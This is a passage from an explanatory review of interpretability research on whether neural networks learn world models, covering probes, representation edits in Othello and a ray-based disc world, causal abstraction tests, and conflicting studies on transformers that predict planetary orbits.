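Here V is the voltage, m∞ is the value m moves towards, and τₘ sets how fast it moves. In tests where the experimenter controls the voltage, the decoded m matched the true m with an R² above 0.99. But the rate of change implied by the networks' own dynamics matched the true rate with an R² of only 0.11 to 0.30.

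The voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976, so most of the high score required no hidden state. When the team applied the same test to recoded versions of the true variables, the rates matched with an R² of 0.970 or more, so correct dynamics can pass the test. The gap arises partly because m changes quickly. An error e in m contributes an error of e/τₘ to its rate of change, so when τₘ is short, a small error in the decoded value can produce a large error in the rate.

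### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common treatment for such errors. An explanation of a network should count as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty and a test against explicit alternatives. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e minimizes

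L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer implied by e)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. If several explanations do equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

A tiny network shows how this can happen. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. "A carries the signal", "B carries the signal" and "both do" all predict the output perfectly. A reader who prefers the simplest explanation would reject the third, which is correct, and have no basis for choosing between the other two. Interventions can identify the correct explanation. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that only B carries the signal. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A does.

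One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without a general statistical theory. The paper argues that many fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe power, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It also acknowledges that a researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and argues only that the choice should be public. Exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

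The choice of null test is harder to settle because it depends on the claim. A randomized network is the right comparison for a claim about what a model has learned, but if a readout is only meant to measure evolutionary distance, it is better compared with a direct calculation from the sequences.

These tests also check only whether an explanation fits the network, not whether it holds in the world. For example, if a model predicts disease by detecting which laboratory processed a sample, an explanation that identifies that signal could pass every test against randomized networks.

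## Testing whether the model uses the quantity

A quantity can be easy to decode from a model's representation and still have no effect on the model's predictions. As an extreme case, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine in *Parasite Features* adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could decode the gender from it perfectly, yet the altered model would give the same output as the original on every input. Probes can't detect that the neuron has no effect because they measure only correlation, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

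An intervention tests for an effect directly:

1. Run the model on an input up to some layer.
2. Change the representation there so that the quantity takes a new value, such as a new position for a disc.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the output.
4. Make the same change in the simulator, and compare the model's output with the simulator's.

The simulator provides the correct new output, including the parts that should have stayed the same. Without it, an experimenter could see only that the output changed, and almost any large disturbance will change it.

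### Editing the board in Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white tokens on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then flip to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games. They did not give it the board or the rules, but after training, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

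At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misread the state of a square (black, white or empty) 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this board information, the team edited its internal representation until the probe read one piece as the other colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edit reduced this to 0.12.

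On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have memorized the right moves for these boards. This is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from something like a board.

The team had to repeat the edit at every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers partly restored the original board from the earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that one layer may be enough to read a quantity, but controlling it may require edits at several. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that edits to the board affected the next move only at certain layers, and that Othello models seem to start using the board about halfway through their layers.

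### The same network in different environments

Brodjian and colleagues asked whether such edits work in general or whether Othello is a special case. They trained the same transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on several environments, changing only its input and output layers where the data required it. Four of the environments are versions of Othello:

- **Standard Othello**, in which an average move flips 2.2 tokens.
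- **Adjacent placement with flips.** A player may place a token next to any token of the same colour. Enclosed tokens still flip, but an average move flips only 0.27.
- **Adjacent placement without flips.** Tokens never change colour, but the legal moves still depend on the colours.
- **Standard placement without flips.** Every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a token's square determines its colour.

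An edit changes the colour of one token after 20 moves. The correct output then gives equal probability to every legal move on the changed board.

The other environments are versions of Rayworld, the world of two moving discs seen through a fan of rays. The standard version has 128 rays, and others have as few as five. An edit moves one disc to a random free position and leaves both velocities unchanged. The correct output is the frame the simulator renders one step later.

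Every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction can't explain a failed edit in any of these environments.

### Three ways to edit and two scores

Let z be the representation, s* the edited simulator state, and Wz + b the output of a linear probe. The team compared three editing methods:

Pseudoinverse injection: z* = z + α W⁺ (s* − Wz − b)
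Gradient steering: z ← z − η ∇L(probe(z), s*), repeated 100 times
Inverse map: z* = g(s*)

With α = 1, pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change to z that moves the linear probe's reading exactly to the target. Other values of α make the change smaller or larger. Gradient steering uses a nonlinear probe and moves z in small steps that reduce the error L between the probe's reading and the target. It does this at a chosen layer and every later one.

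The inverse map is a small network, g, that the team trained to predict the representation from the simulator's state, the reverse of what a probe does. The edit replaces z entirely with g(s*). All three methods learn only from ordinary pairs of simulator states and representations. None is trained to produce the correct edited output, so an edit can't succeed because the method was fitted to that output.

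One score, the edit index, covers only the part of the output that should change:

edit index = (distance to the unedited truth − distance to the edited truth) / (sum of the two distances)

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited simulator and −1 if it matches the unedited one. At +0.82, the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited simulator than to the unedited one.

The other score, edit fidelity, covers the whole output:

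edit fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit)

The team measured both errors against the edited simulator. A fidelity of 0 means the edit brought no improvement, and 1 means a perfect match. Fidelity is needed because an edit could move the right disc but ruin the rest of the frame. The team counted an edit as successful if the index was at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

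### Good decoding with failed edits

The table gives the skill of the linear probe, followed by the edit index without an edit and with each method.

| Environment | Probe skill | No edit | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | −0.93 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | −0.96 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.96 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
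| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.93 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | −0.90 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

In standard Othello, all three methods work. With standard placement and no flips, decoding is perfect, but every edit fails and barely changes the output. Decoding is perfect even on an untrained network, because a token's square determines its colour. The edits fail because no training game contained a token of the "wrong" colour on a square, so the model had no chance to learn what such a token would do.

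Adjacent placement without flips is harder to explain, because the legal moves depend on colour and probes decode the board almost perfectly. But probes decode it just as well from the raw list of moves (0.988), so the high score is no evidence that training created a representation of the board.

In Rayworld, the fidelity was only 0.04, so the frame as a whole barely came closer to the correct one. The index of −0.10 does not establish partial success, because a damaged frame can be about equally far from both truths, which also gives an index near zero. The inverse map reached a fidelity of 0.66.

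A large advantage over an untrained network doesn't guarantee that edits will work either. In a version of Rayworld with smoothly shaded discs, training raised the linear probe's skill from 0.62 to 0.96, yet both probe-based editing methods failed.

Even the successful Rayworld edits lasted for only one prediction, whereas a simulator would have kept the disc in its new place. In a test on 32 cases, the inverse map reached an index of +0.61 on the next frame but fell to −0.63 one step later, because the transformer read the original frames again and they still showed the disc on its old path. The edit persisted only when the team also rewrote the history to match.

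### Why the environments differ

Brodjian and colleagues' explanation is that the Othello model compresses the moves into a board state and computes its prediction from that state, while the Rayworld model never forms a compact description of where the discs are.

In Othello, the inverse map works only after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks. The team also stopped the later blocks from reading earlier moves. Restricting the last two blocks raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from about 2.03, but starting the restriction at the fifth block or earlier raised it by at least 0.258. The model therefore seems to have gathered the information it uses from earlier moves by about the fifth block, which is also where the edits work best.

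In Rayworld, the team applied the model's output layer directly to the representations at earlier layers. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block, and most of the frame appeared after the fifth. The inverse map starts to work at about this depth, so it probably succeeds by writing a partial picture of the next frame, and the model may never have stored the coordinates that the experimenters supplied.

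This would also explain why the form of the target matters. On the 8-ray model, the team replaced the disc's coordinates with 30 categories, each containing all the positions that light up the same rays. Gradient steering then rose from −0.07 to +0.59. Evenly spaced categories, chosen without regard to the rays, raised it to between +0.35 and +0.39. Much of the gain came from using categories at all, and the rest from matching them to the rays.

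The team connects these results to the causal state, which can be coarser than the simulator's state. Flips make the board a complicated function of the moves, and few simpler summaries predict equally well. In Rayworld, recent frames contain most of the information needed to predict the next one, so the model gains little in training from representing positions separately. This explanation fits the results, but the environments also differ in difficulty, and all the models share one architecture.

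### Hiding the next viewpoint

If the explanation is right, a model that must prepare for more possible futures should have to keep more of the simulator's state. To test this, the team rendered each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and told the model the next viewpoint only after it had formed its representation. The step that produced the next frame could read only that representation and the new viewpoint, so a picture of the scene from one angle would no longer be enough.

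With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. Fidelity also rose, from 0.00 to 0.41 and from 0.12 to 0.37, respectively. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, and neither method met the team's standard for success (+0.20 and +0.14).

In another version, the final step could read the whole history after the viewpoint was given, so the model did not have to prepare a general summary in advance. The gain disappeared, with indices of −0.79 and −0.61. Changing the viewpoint alone is therefore not enough to produce the gain. The experiment did not include a model with a fixed viewpoint and restricted access to the history, so the restriction alone may account for part of the improvement. Still, the experiment shows that a change in training can make a quantity much easier to control through a probe.

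### Steering a physics model

Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened on a much larger scientific model. They used Walrus, the fluid model that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied. They compared the model's activations in contrasting physical regimes, such as flows with and without vortices, and took the difference as a direction for the concept. They then injected this direction while the model was predicting a flow. Steering of this kind usually has the form

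v = a(with vortices) − a(without vortices)
a′ = a + c v

where a is the activation and c sets the strength and sign of the change.

The team could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down the predicted evolution. Directions computed from one physical system also worked in others. The team takes this as evidence that Walrus has learned general physical concepts. Transfer makes it less likely that a direction is specific to one dataset, but a direction that blurs or sharpens any pattern would also transfer, and blurring looks much like diffusion. The difference v also contains everything else that separates the two regimes. If the flows with vortices were faster, for example, adding v could change the speed as well.

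These effects show that the flow changes in the intended way, but not that it changes by the right amount. Diffusion offers a simple test. A spot of dye in still fluid spreads along each axis according to

σ²(t) = σ²(0) + 2Dt

where σ² is the variance of the dye's position and D is the diffusion coefficient. If steering really doubles D, the variance must grow twice as fast throughout the prediction, and the total amount of dye must stay the same. A flow that only looks more blurred could fail on either count. The change in speed can be checked against the model's own unsteered prediction, because frame 10 at double speed should match frame 20 at normal speed. For vortices, the natural comparison is a simulation that starts from the altered flow, scored in the same way as the Rayworld edits.

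### A failed edit does not prove absence

In Othello with adjacent placement and no flips, the model's board representation could be edited, but not with one inverse map for the whole game. The map fitted to positions from every stage of the game failed, with an index of −0.03. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted it only to positions after 20 moves, where they made the edits, the index rose to +0.86. This second map also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move.

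A probe-based edit can also fail because it changes the probe's reading and little else, as pseudoinverse injection did in Rayworld. Many representations give the same reading, so the smallest change that corrects the reading may not produce a representation that later layers treat as a moved disc.

One useful control is to copy a representation that the model itself produced. The Rayworld experiment ran the model on a complete history in which the disc had always been on the new path, then copied the resulting vector into the original run. This gave an index of +0.91 at the last layer and +0.86 after the fourth block. The later layers can therefore use a suitable representation, so the probe-based failures come from the editing method. Copying at the input layer reached only −0.09, because it replaces just the current frame and leaves the contradictory history in place. If copying fails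 at a layer, a better probe is unlikely to help there.

### A successful edit can mislead

The inverse map in Rayworld takes positions and velocities and moves the disc, but this doesn't show that the model normally computes with them. At the layer where the map works best, it explains only 34% of the variation in the representation.

An intervention can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with representations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They measured such departures for three common kinds of intervention, and all three produced representations outside the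 natural distribution. One of the three, changing representations along the difference between two averages, is close to the method used on Walrus.

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then be correct for the wrong reason. An unusual pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control a simulation, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally makes its predictions.

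### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory that makes precise what it means for a network to carry out a particular computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a small circuit that has four binary inputs:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They match the circuit to a neural network in which two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they can stand for B₁. The circuit is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and making the matching intervention on the circuit:

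τ(network after intervention i) = circuit after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

The usual test swaps values between two inputs. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the circuit has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. If B₁ instead takes its value from an input that starts with 1, 0, where B₁ = 0, the two B values agree and C should become 1. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network's two hidden units and checks the output. Perfect agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy.

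In most networks, a variable is spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the representation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Unlike the editing methods in Rayworld, the search trains directly on the outputs that successful swaps should produce. This makes the search powerful, but it can also find a connection the network doesn't use.

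Sutter and colleagues found such a connection in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, when it added two-digit numbers. The proposed variable records whether the ones digits carry, as they do in 27 + 64. A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose the representation contains two numbers:

- d is +1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't, but no later layer uses it.
- s is normally 0. Raising it by 1 adds 10 to the answer, and lowering it by 1 subtracts 10.

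A sum with a carry has (d, s) = (1, 0), and one without has (−1, 0). The search may choose the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and swap the position along it. Giving a sum with a carry the value from a sum without one changes (1, 0) to (0, −1), so the answer to 27 + 64 becomes 81 instead of 91, as it should when a carry is removed. The reverse swap adds 10, and a swap between two sums of the same kind changes nothing. The test succeeds every time, although d has no role in the network's own calculation.

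The real search found a plane with this structure. One direction separated sums with and without a carry, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from the representation, accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane could control the answer, but the model barely relied on it for ordinary addition. The team notes that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test is strong evidence of this but not proof.

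### When several abstractions fit

A network can also have more than one correct description. Geiger and colleagues show that the circuit above can be rewritten with D₁ = B₁ and D₂ = C, so that it stores the answer in place of B₂. This loses no information, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed changes the answer, whereas changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed does not. Whether the comparison of A₁ and A₂ affects the output therefore depends on which other variable the experimenter holds fixed. The same ambiguity applies to physical quantities. For example, changing a disc's position while keeping its velocity is a different intervention from changing its position while keeping its destination.

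In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted alternative explanations of how a tiny network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's neurons and pass every swap test, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 different parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

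The number of matches also depends on how flexible the translation may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, under fairly mild conditions such as different inputs never producing the same representation. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task of working out which of two people receives an object. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, as it does for probes, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly.

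Researchers disagree about whether multiple abstractions are a fault. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) accepts that sufficiently complex models will probably have several that are fully correct. Méloux and colleagues note that this need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But it matters for a claim that the model computes its output from one particular physical quantity. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer alternative explanations, with a clear decline up to four tasks. Larger networks had more alternative explanations, and fewer than 2% of the networks in the size comparison had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons.

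## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

A model can use a quantity in its predictions without having learned the law behind it. Since 2025, several teams have trained similar transformers on the paths of planets to test whether the networks learn Newton's law of gravitation, and their conclusions conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the state of an orbit with the law that governs it.

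### State and law

The state of an orbit consists of the numbers that determine what happens next: the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the star's mass. The law is the rule that turns any state into a change of motion. For a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M, Newton's law gives a force towards the star of

F = G m M / r²

where G is a constant. The force is therefore a function of position and mass. Anyone who can read those off a representation can calculate the force, whether or not the model ever does. A model that has the law should also apply the same rule to masses and distances that its training did not cover.

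Dividing the gravitational force on a planet by the planet's mass, m, gives its acceleration, GM/r². Because m cancels, the path of a light planet can be used to calculate the star's mass but not the planet's. A model given only paths can therefore recover the acceleration but not the force in physical units.

### A good predictor that fails on forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that don't affect one another. They represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and it reached an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error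 from assuming the planet doesn't move.

To find out what lay behind these predictions, the team developed the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow several. The probe works as follows:

1. Make up a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on it.
3. Record the copy's predictions on new inputs.
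4. Repeat with many datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

In a board game, the state is the board, and each board gets a random label of 0 or 1. Two scores summarize the result:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The team rescales both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R-IB score but fails on D-IB.

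Orbits have continuous states, so the comparison uses distances between predictions. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a random linear combination of position, velocity and the two masses. For inputs x and x′ they computed

I(x, x′) = − average over datasets D of (prediction_D(x) − prediction_D(x′))²

and compared it with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the transformer generalized from the state, the two would agree. They agreed poorly. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

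The team then fine-tuned the transformer on forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the force vector at 1% of the positions, and the model predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, the model learned to predict the strength of the force. The team analysed these predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine m, M and r by addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, so Newton's law was among the candidates. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

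F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m))
F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + M)

### What the failure shows

The oracle in the force experiments averages the known forces at the two labelled states closest to the new one. It contains no physics, yet its predictions were good, and symbolic regression on them returned Newton's law for all five samples. A learner therefore needs only the state, in convenient coordinates, to pass this test, so passing would not have shown that the transformer had learned the law. Its failure is evidence that it did not generalize by similarity of state after fine-tuning.

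Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws of 1,000 points from a single test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A single function can't follow five different laws on random draws from the same population. More likely, the predictions were so erratic that no short formula fitted them well, and the search for a formula found a different poor fit each time.

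The hidden planet mass also made the second experiment harder for the transformer than for the oracle. Planet masses varied by a factor of 10,000 but barely affected the paths. The oracle received them as inputs, while the transformer had to infer their effect from two labelled forces in each test system. But the hidden mass can't be the whole explanation. In the solar-system experiment, the team scaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and symbolic regression still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁e^(−r).

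Another of the team's experiments suggests that a model can have learned the law of gravity and still fail to apply it. The team gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's path and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Along one orbit the force is a constant divided by r², so one labelled point is enough to calculate the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models could have written down Newton's law if asked.

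The Othello results support the same conclusion. The team's transformer almost always chose a legal move, but it scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with no training on games. The trained model tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves, with a D-IB of 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. Yet Li and colleagues had changed the representation of the board inside a similar network and obtained the right moves for the new board. The networks were not the same, but together the results suggest that a model can use a state for the task it was trained on without relying on it when fine-tuned for another.

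### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law. They look for the cause in how it was trained, and make three changes.

The first concerns the bins. Two neighbouring bins are only 0.014 astronomical units apart (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), but the network starts with unrelated random vectors for them and has to learn that they are close. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. On a simpler task with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error follows

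1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They avoid the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. They regard a poor map as fatal to learning gravity, because the network needs distances to compute forces. But the original model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have recovered much of what the linear probe missed.

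Continuous predictions tend to drift because each small error feeds into the next step. The second change is therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learns to correct such errors. With the best noise level, the continuous model predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins at every data size tested.

The third change limits how far back the model can look. Newton's law determines acceleration, so for a short time step Δt the next position depends on just the last two:

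x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + Δt² · acceleration

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its long and short axes. The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

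They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. Between the two lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network, and the ellipse became easier to read.

Fitting the ellipse is enough for prediction because an undisturbed planet repeats the same path. All the stars in this dataset have the same mass, so the size of the ellipse also fixes how long one revolution takes. The networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately, probably because many positions determine an ellipse more reliably than two.

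The two descriptions also contain the same information. In units where GM = 1, a planet at distance r with speed v moves on an ellipse whose half-length a satisfies

1/a = 2/r − v²

A planet's position and velocity determine the shape and orientation of its ellipse, and the calculation also works in reverse, from the ellipse and the planet's place on it. The Keplerian network may therefore still represent the full state. It makes different coordinates easy to read, and accurate prediction alone doesn't determine which coordinates those are.

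The high score for force at a context length of 2 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives the acceleration as a linear combination of three positions. Two are the network's inputs and the third is its prediction, so a linear probe can recover the acceleration from any layer that holds all three. The formula is a poor approximation for the tightest orbits, which have only about 11 time steps per revolution, so the network must do more than apply it to predict those. Because the star's mass never varies, force depends on position alone, and the experiment can't show whether the network has learned how force changes with mass.

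In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that "world models are not unique" and that a Keplerian model is a valid one. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. On this view, the original transformer learned something real about orbits, and the failed force test shows only that what it learned was not Newton's theory.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

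*The Observer Effect in World Models* offers a different explanation: fine-tuning changes the representation it is supposed to examine. The team trained a transformer on the same orbit task, froze it, and fitted a linear readout to predict force from one of its layers. They evaluated the readout on 50 sets of systems outside the range of the training data.

They give a theoretical reason to expect such a readout to work. If a model predicts by adding an increment to the current state, then the error of the best linear readout of a quantity's change is at most

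C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a term that shrinks as Δt⁴

Here ε is the model's prediction error, K measures how quickly the quantity's slope changes as the state changes, and Var(x) is the spread of states. Accurate prediction reduces only the first term. The slope of the gravitational force changes quickly near the star, so the bound does not guarantee a good reading there.

The controls show how much each method could recover:

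| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear readout of the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Separate linear readout for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Small neural network on the frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The team prefers a single readout for all time steps because separate readouts for each step can adapt to the planet's changing direction and do part of the calculation themselves.

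The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 suggests that force is easier to read from the network than from its input. But force is a nonlinear function of position, so a linear readout of the raw input is bound to do poorly. A small neural network trained on the raw positions would be a fairer baseline. The controls include neither this nor an untrained transformer. The team also chose the layer by its score on the 50 test sets, which slightly favours the frozen readout.

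The team compared the network before and after fine-tuning to locate the damage. The weights in the middle and later blocks changed by about 10%, and the representations there lost most of their similarity to the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass held steady. This is clear evidence that fine-tuning alters the representation, but a fall of 0.15 is too small to show that it erased speed or distance, and can't by itself explain a drop from 0.91 to 0.05.

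The two methods also used different training labels. The frozen readout used 10,000 trajectories from the same broad range as the model's original training data. The fine-tuning data, copied from Vafa and colleagues, contained only stars of one solar mass. Some of the failure on other systems may therefore come from the narrow range of the labels, which could also cause errors in a frozen readout. The learning rate may matter too, because a higher rate usually changes a network more. The paper lists 0.001 for adaptation, whereas Vafa and colleagues used 0.0002 for their force vectors.

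Fine-tuning does not always do such damage. In one of the paper's fluid simulations, full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.81 for internal energy, almost the same as the frozen readout's 0.83. In a simulated supernova, which the original model predicted poorly, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71. In that case, the model probably learned during fine-tuning what the test was supposed to measure. A score after fine-tuning can therefore understate or overstate what the model had learned beforehand.

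The paper's claim to have recovered the inverse-square law rests on symbolic regression, and this evidence is weaker than the correlation of 0.91. The simplest formula for the frozen readout was

F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

which increases with distance, whereas gravity weakens. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that the team describes as residual noise. So the search found an inverse-square term, but not the complete law with its product of masses. On the real planets' orbits, the frozen readout did much better than the fine-tuned model, which predicted a repulsive force for Jupiter. But its correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70%.

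### A follow-up from November 2026

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reading on transformers of about the same size, trained on 100,000 simulated systems. They fitted linear readouts of acceleration to four frozen models. The errors were 0.987 to 0.994 times those of a readout that always returns zero. The readouts barely captured the direction either, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between predicted and true accelerations, where 1 is perfect.

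These results are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.91, but the experiments differ in important ways. The new models had a hundredth of the training data and predicted movements relative to the star. The wide range of accelerations may also have hurt the readout. Orbits ranged from 0.3 to 32 astronomical units in size, so the acceleration around a given star varied by a factor of about 11,000. A readout fitted by minimizing squared error then depends mostly on the few planets closest to their stars.

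Christou and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test with 25 labelled forces per orbit. Their ordinary model reached an average direction cosine of 0.34 on 16 orbits. A model given force labels throughout its original training did no better, at 0.28. If that model had learned forces, its low score would show that the test can miss such learning. But in a separate check on one orbit, related force-trained models predicted directions slightly less accurately than a single fixed direction would have, so they may have learned little from the extra labels. The comparison also used only one training run of each model.

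A comparison over five training runs gives firmer evidence that predicting orbits and learning forces are separate abilities. Training the model to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the average forecasting error from 0.86 to 0.14. But after fine-tuning on forces, the average direction cosine was 0.29 with or without this extra training.

### The studies side by side

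| Study | Training data | Source of the force reading | Standard for having learned gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | 10 million systems, stars of varying mass, binned positions | Fine-tuning the whole model on a few labels | Generalizes to new tasks from the Newtonian state |
| Liu and colleagues | Orbits around stars of one mass, continuous positions | Linear probe on the frozen model | Force is easier to read than the ellipse |
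| *The Observer Effect in World Models* | 10 million systems, after Vafa and colleagues | Linear readout of the frozen model | Force is readable on unfamiliar systems |
| Christou and colleagues | 100,000 systems, binned positions | Both methods | Forecasting, frozen readouts and adapted readouts count separately |

The findings contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. A transformer could represent the state in a way that lets force be read from it, predict orbits by continuing an ellipse, and still generalize badly after fine-tuning on a few labels. The papers conflict most clearly over whether ordinary training is enough. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* states that the law is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases, while *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports readable forces in a model with none of the three changes. Both could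 be right, because finding readable forces in a model doesn't establish that it has learned the law.

None of these experiments establishes that a network has learned Newton's law. A model can fail the fine-tuning test for reasons other than lacking the law, and it can pass the readout tests by computing the force at each position without a general rule. It could do this by memorizing an acceleration for each region of space and interpolating between them. The force could then be decoded perfectly within the training range, but the memorized accelerations would be wrong for a star ten times heavier.

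### Experiments that would separate the positions

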